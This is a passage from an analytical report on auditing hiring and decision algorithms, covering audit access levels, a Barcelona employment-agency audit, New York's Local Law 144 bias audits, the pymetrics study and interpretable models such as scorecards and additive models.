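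Cen and Alur instead look for the least access that still makes an audit meaningful. They choose black-box access for four main reasons. It tests the actual model rather than the plans for it, it exposes less of the company's technology and private data, the same test still works after the developer redesigns the model, and it takes less money and expertise. They accept that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, so the two papers are closer in position than their titles suggest. The main dispute is over how much access to require beyond black-box. Cen and Alur think that full access is often unnecessary and that audits tailored to every system would not scale.

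Black-box results are not guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, because an organisation that knows the test can present a system that does well on it.

Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, tested part of the dispute by experiment. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups, then trained a separate program to estimate each classifier's gap from its outputs for 4 to 100 queries. They varied the number of queries, the size of the estimating program and how much access it had to the classifier's internals. With a reasonably large program, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger program cut it by 2 to 10 points, and access to internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

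This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the outputs are already visible. The set-up was easier than a real audit because each classifier had only five inputs and the program could learn from 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps were known. It also didn't test whether internals help explain or repair a gap, which is much of why Casper and colleagues want them.

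A second experiment, with a different result, tested whether a program could detect if a developer had reported a model's real responses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program that saw only yes/no predictions scored about 0.5, however much data it had. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7. So an auditor can measure a gap quite well from outside if they trust the company's answers, but they have a strong reason to ask for more access if they don't.

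Access to internals also has limits. In a third experiment, programs built to detect lies from language models' internals scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds.

Companies object to deeper access because auditors could leak trade secrets, personal data or the model itself. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. The company can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers, so that the model never leaves them. It can let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can also make auditors liable for leaks, as they do in finance. These are reasonable answers to most of the objection, but some technical results would still allow an outsider to reconstruct a model, and nobody has yet settled how to prevent this while giving auditors enough freedom. Brundage and colleagues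 define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. They consider the top two, which rely least on trust, not yet feasible.

An auditor can learn a great deal about hiring software from its decision logs, which the employer or agency using the software can keep itself. The secrecy of the model is therefore often a smaller obstacle than it seems.

### An audit of a public employment agency

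*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit based mainly on such logs. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform. An EU research project paid for the audit and limited it to bias and fairness, and the agency cooperated. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

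The audit divided the process into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a list of profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

The auditors compared the candidates with the city's workforce, then calculated impact ratios by sex, age, education, origin, salary and type of contract. They also tested whether chance could explain the gaps and tracked shortlisting rates from year to year.

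The overall result looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's. The shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job and candidate looked much less equal:

| | Women | Men | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
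| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work, but worse for better-paid and full-time work. The process also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, and women's average was lower within 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of shortlisted candidates.

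These gaps are too consistent to dismiss, but they do not prove that the process treated equally qualified people differently. The agency's data did not include skills, qualifications or experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. The same person can also appear in many pairings, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results.

Some of the other findings are weaker. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but this finding rests on 285 records, of which about ten led to a shortlist. Nobody over 55 appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. That could mean exclusion, or that someone removed older people's records when preparing the file. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU to employers, but gives the size of that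 group as 242. Since 0.077% of 242 is less than one person, at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The reassuring figure compares registered candidates with people hired, so it reflects the choices of analysts and employers as well as the software. It is also incomplete, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions. It therefore only partly supports Galdón-Clavell's conclusion that an audit of the model's output alone would have passed the system. A simple check at the earlier shortlisting stage would have revealed a disparity. In 2017, roughly 18% of all candidates reached a shortlist, and the rate for women was about 6.5 percentage points below the rate for men. If there were about as many women as men that year, the ratio of women's rate to men's was around 0.7. By 2022 the gap was below 1.3 points and the ratio was close to 0.9, so the result of an audit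 could have depended on when it was done.

An audit of TalentClue alone would certainly have missed how people used it. The search form lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, so an analyst could exclude every woman from a search, however fair the matching software was. The agency kept no record of the filters and keywords its analysts chose, the profiles that TalentClue left out, or the reasons for each shortlist. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how its matching works.

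*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to get accurate and relevant evidence for concrete questions. The system in Barcelona met that standard only in part, because the auditors could measure gaps but could not tell whether the candidates, the software or the analysts caused them. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies record search terms and human decisions, monitor the gaps continuously and make access to a vendor's evaluations a condition of purchase. A log of the filters would have shown whether analysts were excluding people by sex or age, and the agency could have kept one without access to the vendor's model.

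## What have legally required bias audits found and missed?

The employment agency in Barcelona chose to cooperate with its auditors, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires many employers to have their algorithms audited for bias. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). The audits published since then show what requiring disparity tests has produced in practice, and records from one large vendor show what such tests can miss.

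### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to three situations:

- The employer relies on the software's output alone.
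- The employer uses several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached by other means.

The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the score no more weight than other factors, even if it covers a competitor using the same software. It also does not cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

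A covered employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped build the software, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, and the vendor may arrange the audit itself. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer then publishes a summary on its website, including the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.

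Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. The rule does not give candidates a right to opt out, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes one. The notice must explain how to request a different process if one is available, but the employer need not offer one.

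Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. According to the department's answers, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". One worked example in the rule concerns software that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, although the second figure is based on only 12 people. An employer that published these ratios could keep using the software under Local Law 144, and only ordinary discrimination laws could stop it.

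If the software gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the law has the auditor compare the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps at every point in the range of scores, since employers choose different thresholds.

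### Few employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired graduates of Cornell University. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

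The lack of a published audit at about 95% of these employers doesn't show that they were breaking the law. An employer without one may not use such software, or may have decided that its use falls outside the definition. It may also have sent its notices by email, never heard of the law, or chosen to keep a finished audit private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so nobody can calculate a violation rate from public information. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York.

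The unpublished audits are probably worse than the published ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, products on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The auditors' impressions are not a measurement, and Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the evidence is consistent with it.

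Enforcement did little to change this. The city relied on complaints, and by September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The lack of complaints is weak evidence of good behaviour, because few rejected applicants know that software screened them. When the state comptroller reviewed the city's work, 75% of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department, as DLA Piper recounts. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

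The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, more staff and a new analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their hiring software in case the department contacts them. Tougher enforcement could expose employers that are withholding audits, but it would not affect those that can truthfully say the score is only one factor among several.

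### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from 44 reports, counting each combination of product and job in a report as a separate audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Much of the difference between this result and the nine low ratios in 386 (2.3%) comes from the number of ratios in each audit. A full audit under the city's rule covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. In each of these three comparisons, the group with the highest selection rate has a ratio of 1 by definition, which leaves 20 ratios that could be low. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, 38% of audits would contain at least one. Many of the groups are also small, so their ratios can be low by chance. The 53% is a good reason to look more closely at these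 products, but it is not an estimate of how many discriminate.

All of the low ratios appeared in the results by race or for combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

The data behind the ratios are a bigger problem. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the rule allows when there are too few real records. The department set no standards for test data, and some auditors used a random-number generator that made every score in a range equally likely for every invented applicant. With 1,000 invented men and 1,000 invented women, about half of each group will score above the median and the impact ratio will be close to 1 whatever the real software does,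 so the audit provides no information about the product. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Audits of real applicants are also often hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the software was screening for in 62% of all the audits. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted reports on software from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses, so a reader can't tell how much of a report concerns the employer that posted it. As explained above, missing answers about race and sex could also push many of the published ratios below 0.8.

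An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. The city's rule also contains an error. Its main worked example gives Hispanic applicants a ratio of 0.97, based on 204 selected out of 408. The table for combinations of race and sex shows only 172 Hispanic applicants selected out of 395, and the 13 people missing from it can't account for the other 32 selections. The smaller figures match the totals for men and women, and they give a ratio of 0.84.

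Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing software company Eticas.ai, object in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that this excludes some of the people the law should protect, such as Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who make up far less than 2% of the city's population. The objection is only partly right, because the employer must still publish the excluded group's size and selection rate, which lets readers calculate the ratio themselves. The ratio would also mean very little for a group of five people.

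Companies made large claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor marked products as having "passed", sometimes when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a product had failed.

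### How pooling hides a gap

The rule lets an auditor combine records from several employers, even if they were filling different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the result only if it contributed its own data or has never used the software before. Combining records helps because the results for a single job often rest on very few people, but it can also hide large gaps.

Suppose one model screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

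| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 for group B |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.50 for group A |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a gap of 40 percentage points, far too large to be explained by chance. The pooled ratio is perfect because the two gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out. If job 1 is a well-paid engineering job and job 2 is in a warehouse, group B's higher selection rate for the warehouse job doesn't help its members who wanted to be engineers.

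A pooled average can hide a severe gap in one job out of ten, even if gaps in the other jobs don't fully offset it, because the nine ordinary jobs dominate the average. Pooling can also create a gap where individual jobs have none, as with the Berkeley admissions figures. An auditor therefore needs to see the results for each job before drawing a conclusion from the total.

### The pymetrics case

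The hiring firm pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics normally recommends those who score above 0.5.

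Wilson and colleagues published an outside audit of pymetrics in 2021, which the company had funded. They inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers later analysed selection rates across all its clients and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment rules.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used much more data, covering 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers' contract gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research. The pooled figures again looked fine. The models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest of these four impact ratios was 0.525/0.583 = 0.90.

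The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant under the z-test described above, and they left out positions where too few applicants had stated their race. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
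|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Of the 772 positions tested, 10.62%, or about 82, showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black candidates, and 30.70% of Black candidates applied to at least one of them. Among applications from Asian candidates, 14.74% went to positions with adverse impact against Asian candidates.

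The gaps were also large. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants would have succeeded. That is an average shortfall of 29 percentage points, which is not visible in the pooled ratio of 0.90.

The later findings do not show that Wilson and colleagues made a mistake. They inspected seven models, whereas the later dataset includes 555, and they looked at how pymetrics built the models instead of at what happened to applicants. A model can satisfy a constraint on the data available during training and still produce a gap among the people who later apply for a particular job. This probably explains most of the difference between the findings, though neither study tested it. The constraint may even have reduced the gaps, but nobody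 knows how large they would have been without it. Because the 2021 audit did not examine applicants' outcomes, clients could not treat it as proof that their own models had no adverse impact.

About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the problem as a result, because with more complete data they could have tested more positions and identified more affected people. They are very likely right about the number of positions and people. The percentages could be higher or lower, since applicants who withhold their race may differ from those who state it.

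The study has other limits. The records stop in 2022 and concern games, so they are poor evidence about the language models that now read CVs. Some employers used the scores in their own way, such as by dividing applicants into five tiers. The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. They established the kind of disparity that can start a legal case, but an employer might still have been able to justify it.

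### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Bommasani and colleagues used the same records to follow applicants across employers, which an audit under Local Law 144 does not attempt. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the decisions were independent, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Among people who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten.

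The researchers' baseline is more careful than this because it uses each position's actual rejection rate. It gives the chance that all the applications would be rejected if each position had a different, randomly chosen applicant. The actual share of applicants rejected every time was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused models and test results. At least 42 models served more than one company, so a person who applied to two companies with the same model could get the same score twice. Few applicants were in that position. More commonly, pymetrics reused a person's game results for any application within 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them at several employers.

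To see whether these applicants could have succeeded by applying elsewhere, the researchers ran 939 people through 495 models. Each person got at least 52 recommendations, but someone who applies to only a few jobs may never reach the models that would recommend them. In a simulation where people applied to jobs connected to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

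It is harder to say how much of this the vendor causes. People who are badly suited to one job are often badly suited to similar jobs, so separate human recruiters would reject many of the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where total rejections matched the independent baseline. But Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be about equally appealing to each employer. Real applicants vary much more, so their rejections would probably be more correlated even without a shared vendor, and the comparison therefore suggests but does not prove that the vendor is the cause.

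The cause may not matter much to a rejected applicant. Repeated rejection can lengthen unemployment, and many of the people affected will not share a protected attribute. A disparity test could therefore show no gap between groups even if the same individuals were rejected everywhere they applied.

### The law in December 2026

European employers do not yet have a comparable duty, because the EU AI Act's obligations for hiring software start in December 2027. The Act will generally let vendors assess their own compliance under Article 43, without an outside auditor, and it sets no maximum gap between groups. Unlike Local Law 144, it will require documentation, risk management and checks of the training data for bias.

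Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers the platform's duties under the Act, including assessing risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Unlike a New York auditor, the auditor must give an overall opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the platform has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The Act also gives researchers a way to access platforms' data, and Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider something similar for hiring.

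The US federal retreat from disparate impact also includes an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to give such cases low priority. New York's audits will survive the loss of the federal guidelines, because the city's own rule contains the formula for the impact ratio. But the retreat weakens the consequences of a bad result. Local Law 144 was meant to work partly through employers' fear that a federal agency would read their published ratios, and that fear is now much smaller. Employers still face private lawsuits and the city's own human rights law.

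Some states regulate hiring software without requiring an audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. A court there may weigh whether an employer tested its software for bias, which gives employers a reason to test but lets them choose how. California was tightening its scrutiny of hiring software in July, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

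### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for requiring audits by law is that outsiders would otherwise know very little. Local Law 144 has many faults, but without it there would not be 116 audits to study. The most revealing study of a hiring vendor depended on that vendor's goodwill, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data or even from asking applicants about race. A legal duty to audit would remove the advantage that companies now gain by not checking for bias.

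Opponents can reply that employers have strong reasons to avoid a duty to publish. At the top rate of $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 is useful evidence for the plaintiff. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may sensibly advise a client not to publish and to risk the fine. A legal safe harbour for employers that publish would reduce this problem, but it would also protect some that deserve to lose in court.

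A weak audit can also do harm. It costs money, and a company can show it to applicants and clients who will not notice that the scores were random numbers. The law left important details open. Cen and Alur point out that it lets the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Most of the failures in New York came from choices that another legislature could make differently. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use the software, and that the regulator keep all audits in one public place. This would make a missing audit visible once an employer had admitted to being covered, but it would not settle which products the law covers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, since auditors now depend on data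 from the companies they audit. Random checks are familiar from other kinds of regulation, and they would probably do more for honesty than requiring more statistics.

Bommasani and colleagues' main proposal is to measure adverse impact for each position, which is hard to do because many positions have too few applicants to test. In their data, 974 of the 1,746 positions had too few Black applicants of known race, even though pymetrics' clients were mostly very large employers. At a smaller company, almost every position would have too few applicants. An auditor could report the pooled ratio alongside the result for each position that is large enough to test, and state how many people applied for the positions that were not.

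## What does a model that is interpretable by design show?

The main interpretable models are scorecards, rule lists, decision trees and additive models. When an audit finds a gap in one of these models, anyone who has the formula can look up which inputs lowered an applicant's score.

### Scorecards, rule lists and trees

A scorecard adds and subtracts whole-number points, as the hypothetical company's points system does. Experts wrote scorecards by hand long before software could fit them to data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions a 1928 model of parole violations that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Rudin also includes a modern scorecard that predicts whether police will arrest someone within three years of release, which an algorithm called RiskSLIM fitted to criminal records.

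| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

Suppose a 24-year-old applies for parole with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance. The score is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. A score of s means a risk of 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s)), which is 88.1% for this applicant. If the release came after the applicant's 25th birthday, the score would be 2 and the risk 73.1%. Nobody's actual risk falls that much overnight, but a parole board can see the cut-off and allow for it.

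RiskSLIM chooses the points bⱼ, each a whole number from −10 to 10, to minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + λ × number of non-zero bⱼ

Here y is 1 for people whom police arrested again and −1 for the rest. The average is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened, and λ is the penalty for each extra line on the scorecard. Fitting an ordinary model and rounding its numbers tends to lose accuracy, so the algorithm must search combinations of whole numbers. This takes a few minutes with a moderate number of variables. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a medical scorecard by hand.

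A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

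CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that the list has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list's first line treats men and women differently, which is easy to notice.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Older methods build the tree by repeatedly adding the most useful next question, and can end up with 200 questions where five would do. Newer methods search for the best small tree. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that models built to be this compact take significantly longer to train.

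### Additive models

Scorecards and short rule lists handle a variable such as age crudely. A generalised additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of the event, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The constant β₀ sets the baseline, fⱼ is the curve for variable j, and fᵢⱼ is an adjustment for the pair of variables i and j, which people can view as a heat map. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair adjustments, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

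The most widely tested version is the explainable boosting machine. In outline, the software fits it like this:

1. Start with every curve flat, so that everyone gets the baseline prediction.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using one variable only, and add a fraction of the result to that variable's curve.
3. Do the same for the next variable, and cycle through all of them many times.
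4. Rank the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and add the best ones.
5. Repeat on random resamples of the data and average the curves. The spread between resamples gives a rough error bar.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, presents a model of pneumonia deaths. Its baseline score is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both and nothing else unusual, the total is −0.85, a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30%.

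### Why asthma seemed to protect people

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real.

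Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The data therefore reflected their risk with prompt, aggressive treatment, but the project needed an estimate of their risk without it. Sending them home as low-risk would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

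The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns nobody could see.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to data on 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could see the effect in a graph. An expert can delete that graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model.

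By then the researchers knew to look for asthma, so the other graphs are better evidence that readable curves help. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason, and both had gone unnoticed in the original project. The heart-rate curve revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because staff had entered 0 for anyone whose rate they assumed was normal.

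Noticing a bad curve is easier than correcting it. The data cannot show how people with asthma fare without intensive care, so the new value has to come from a doctor's judgement. The edited model will probably also score worse on test data, because they contain the same pattern. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model works well for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. The 2015 paper describes how to make the repair but does not test an edited model on patients.

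Additive models can also grow too large to read. The same paper includes a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk. For one patient, the top four were all counts of hospital stays over different periods. They added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21, which together triple the odds of readmission. Someone who looked at only one of those curves would see the odds rise by 37% at most. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps for pairs are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge, and proposes restricting each one to a single smooth hill or valley.

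### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. The argument has four premises:

- A separate explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the opaque model everywhere, it could replace it.
- Opaque models invite mistakes by the people who use them. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this.
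- When the data are structured and the variables meaningful, an interpretable model is usually about as accurate.
- In a high-stakes decision, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable one.

Rudin concludes that for some decisions the law might forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder proposal would require sellers of opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

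The premise about faithfulness is right for a complete account of a model, but people often need only a partial one. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" can be exactly true without describing the rest of the formula. The premise about mistakes is partly about secrecy and long forms rather than interpretability. Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it, but staff would still make typing errors in a form with 130 entries. The premise about cost is reasonable, though the vendor pays for the extra work while a flaw in the model harms someone else.

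The remaining issue is accuracy, which matters most because the ban would sacrifice little if Rudin is right about it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms, while understanding and reprocessing the data improved it much more. The milder proposal looks more workable, since it produces a number that outsiders can challenge. Both proposals depend on vendors making an honest attempt at an interpretable model, because a vendor could build a poor one and report that it performed worse.

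### How much accuracy is lost?

On many tables of data about people, the loss is negligible. Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared a boosting machine with nine other models for heart-disease screening. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) used 40 datasets, 24 of them real-world. The table gives the AUC, where 1 is a perfect score.

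| Task | Additive model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Heart-disease screening | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Average of 24 real-world datasets | 0.908 | 0.909 |

A tougher comparison shows a larger gap. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053, trying up to 200 settings for each model. It rated the models by how often one beats another, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning ten times out of 11. At their best, boosting machines scored 1,292, the popular boosted-tree software XGBoost 1,446 and the leading neural network 1,569. At those ratings, the neural network would beat the boosting machine on about 83% of datasets.

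Such ratings depend on how often a method wins, not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also compared errors, and on average the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the boosting machine's. A reduction of that size would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.87. A lender with millions of customers would pay for that difference. For an employer that uses a manager's opinion as the label, errors in that opinion probably matter more.

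The best opaque models have since improved. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a large model, pretrained on artificial tables, that beats all others on the same benchmark by a significant margin without tuning.

Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.476 out of a maximum of 1, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942. In Koike's tests on bicycle rental data, a boosting machine without pairs of variables had a typical error of 100 rentals, and one with pairs had an error of 49. Commuting hours probably matter only on working days, and a model with separate curves for hour and day cannot express that. Pairs are not enough when the outcome depends on many variables acting together, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models then lose performance.

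The claim fails most clearly for images and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a scorecard of pixels would be useless. Rudin describes a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of stored examples, with roughly the same accuracy as the original network. The network does use these comparisons to classify the bird, but a person still has to guess why it rates two patches as similar. No scorecard can read a CV as a language model does. An employer could have a language model extract the years of experience and then apply a scorecard, but only the scoring would be interpretable.

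### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate interpretable models. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains all models whose error is within some small tolerance of the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple model. The argument is plausible, but it does not guarantee that such a model exists for any particular dataset or that anyone can find it.

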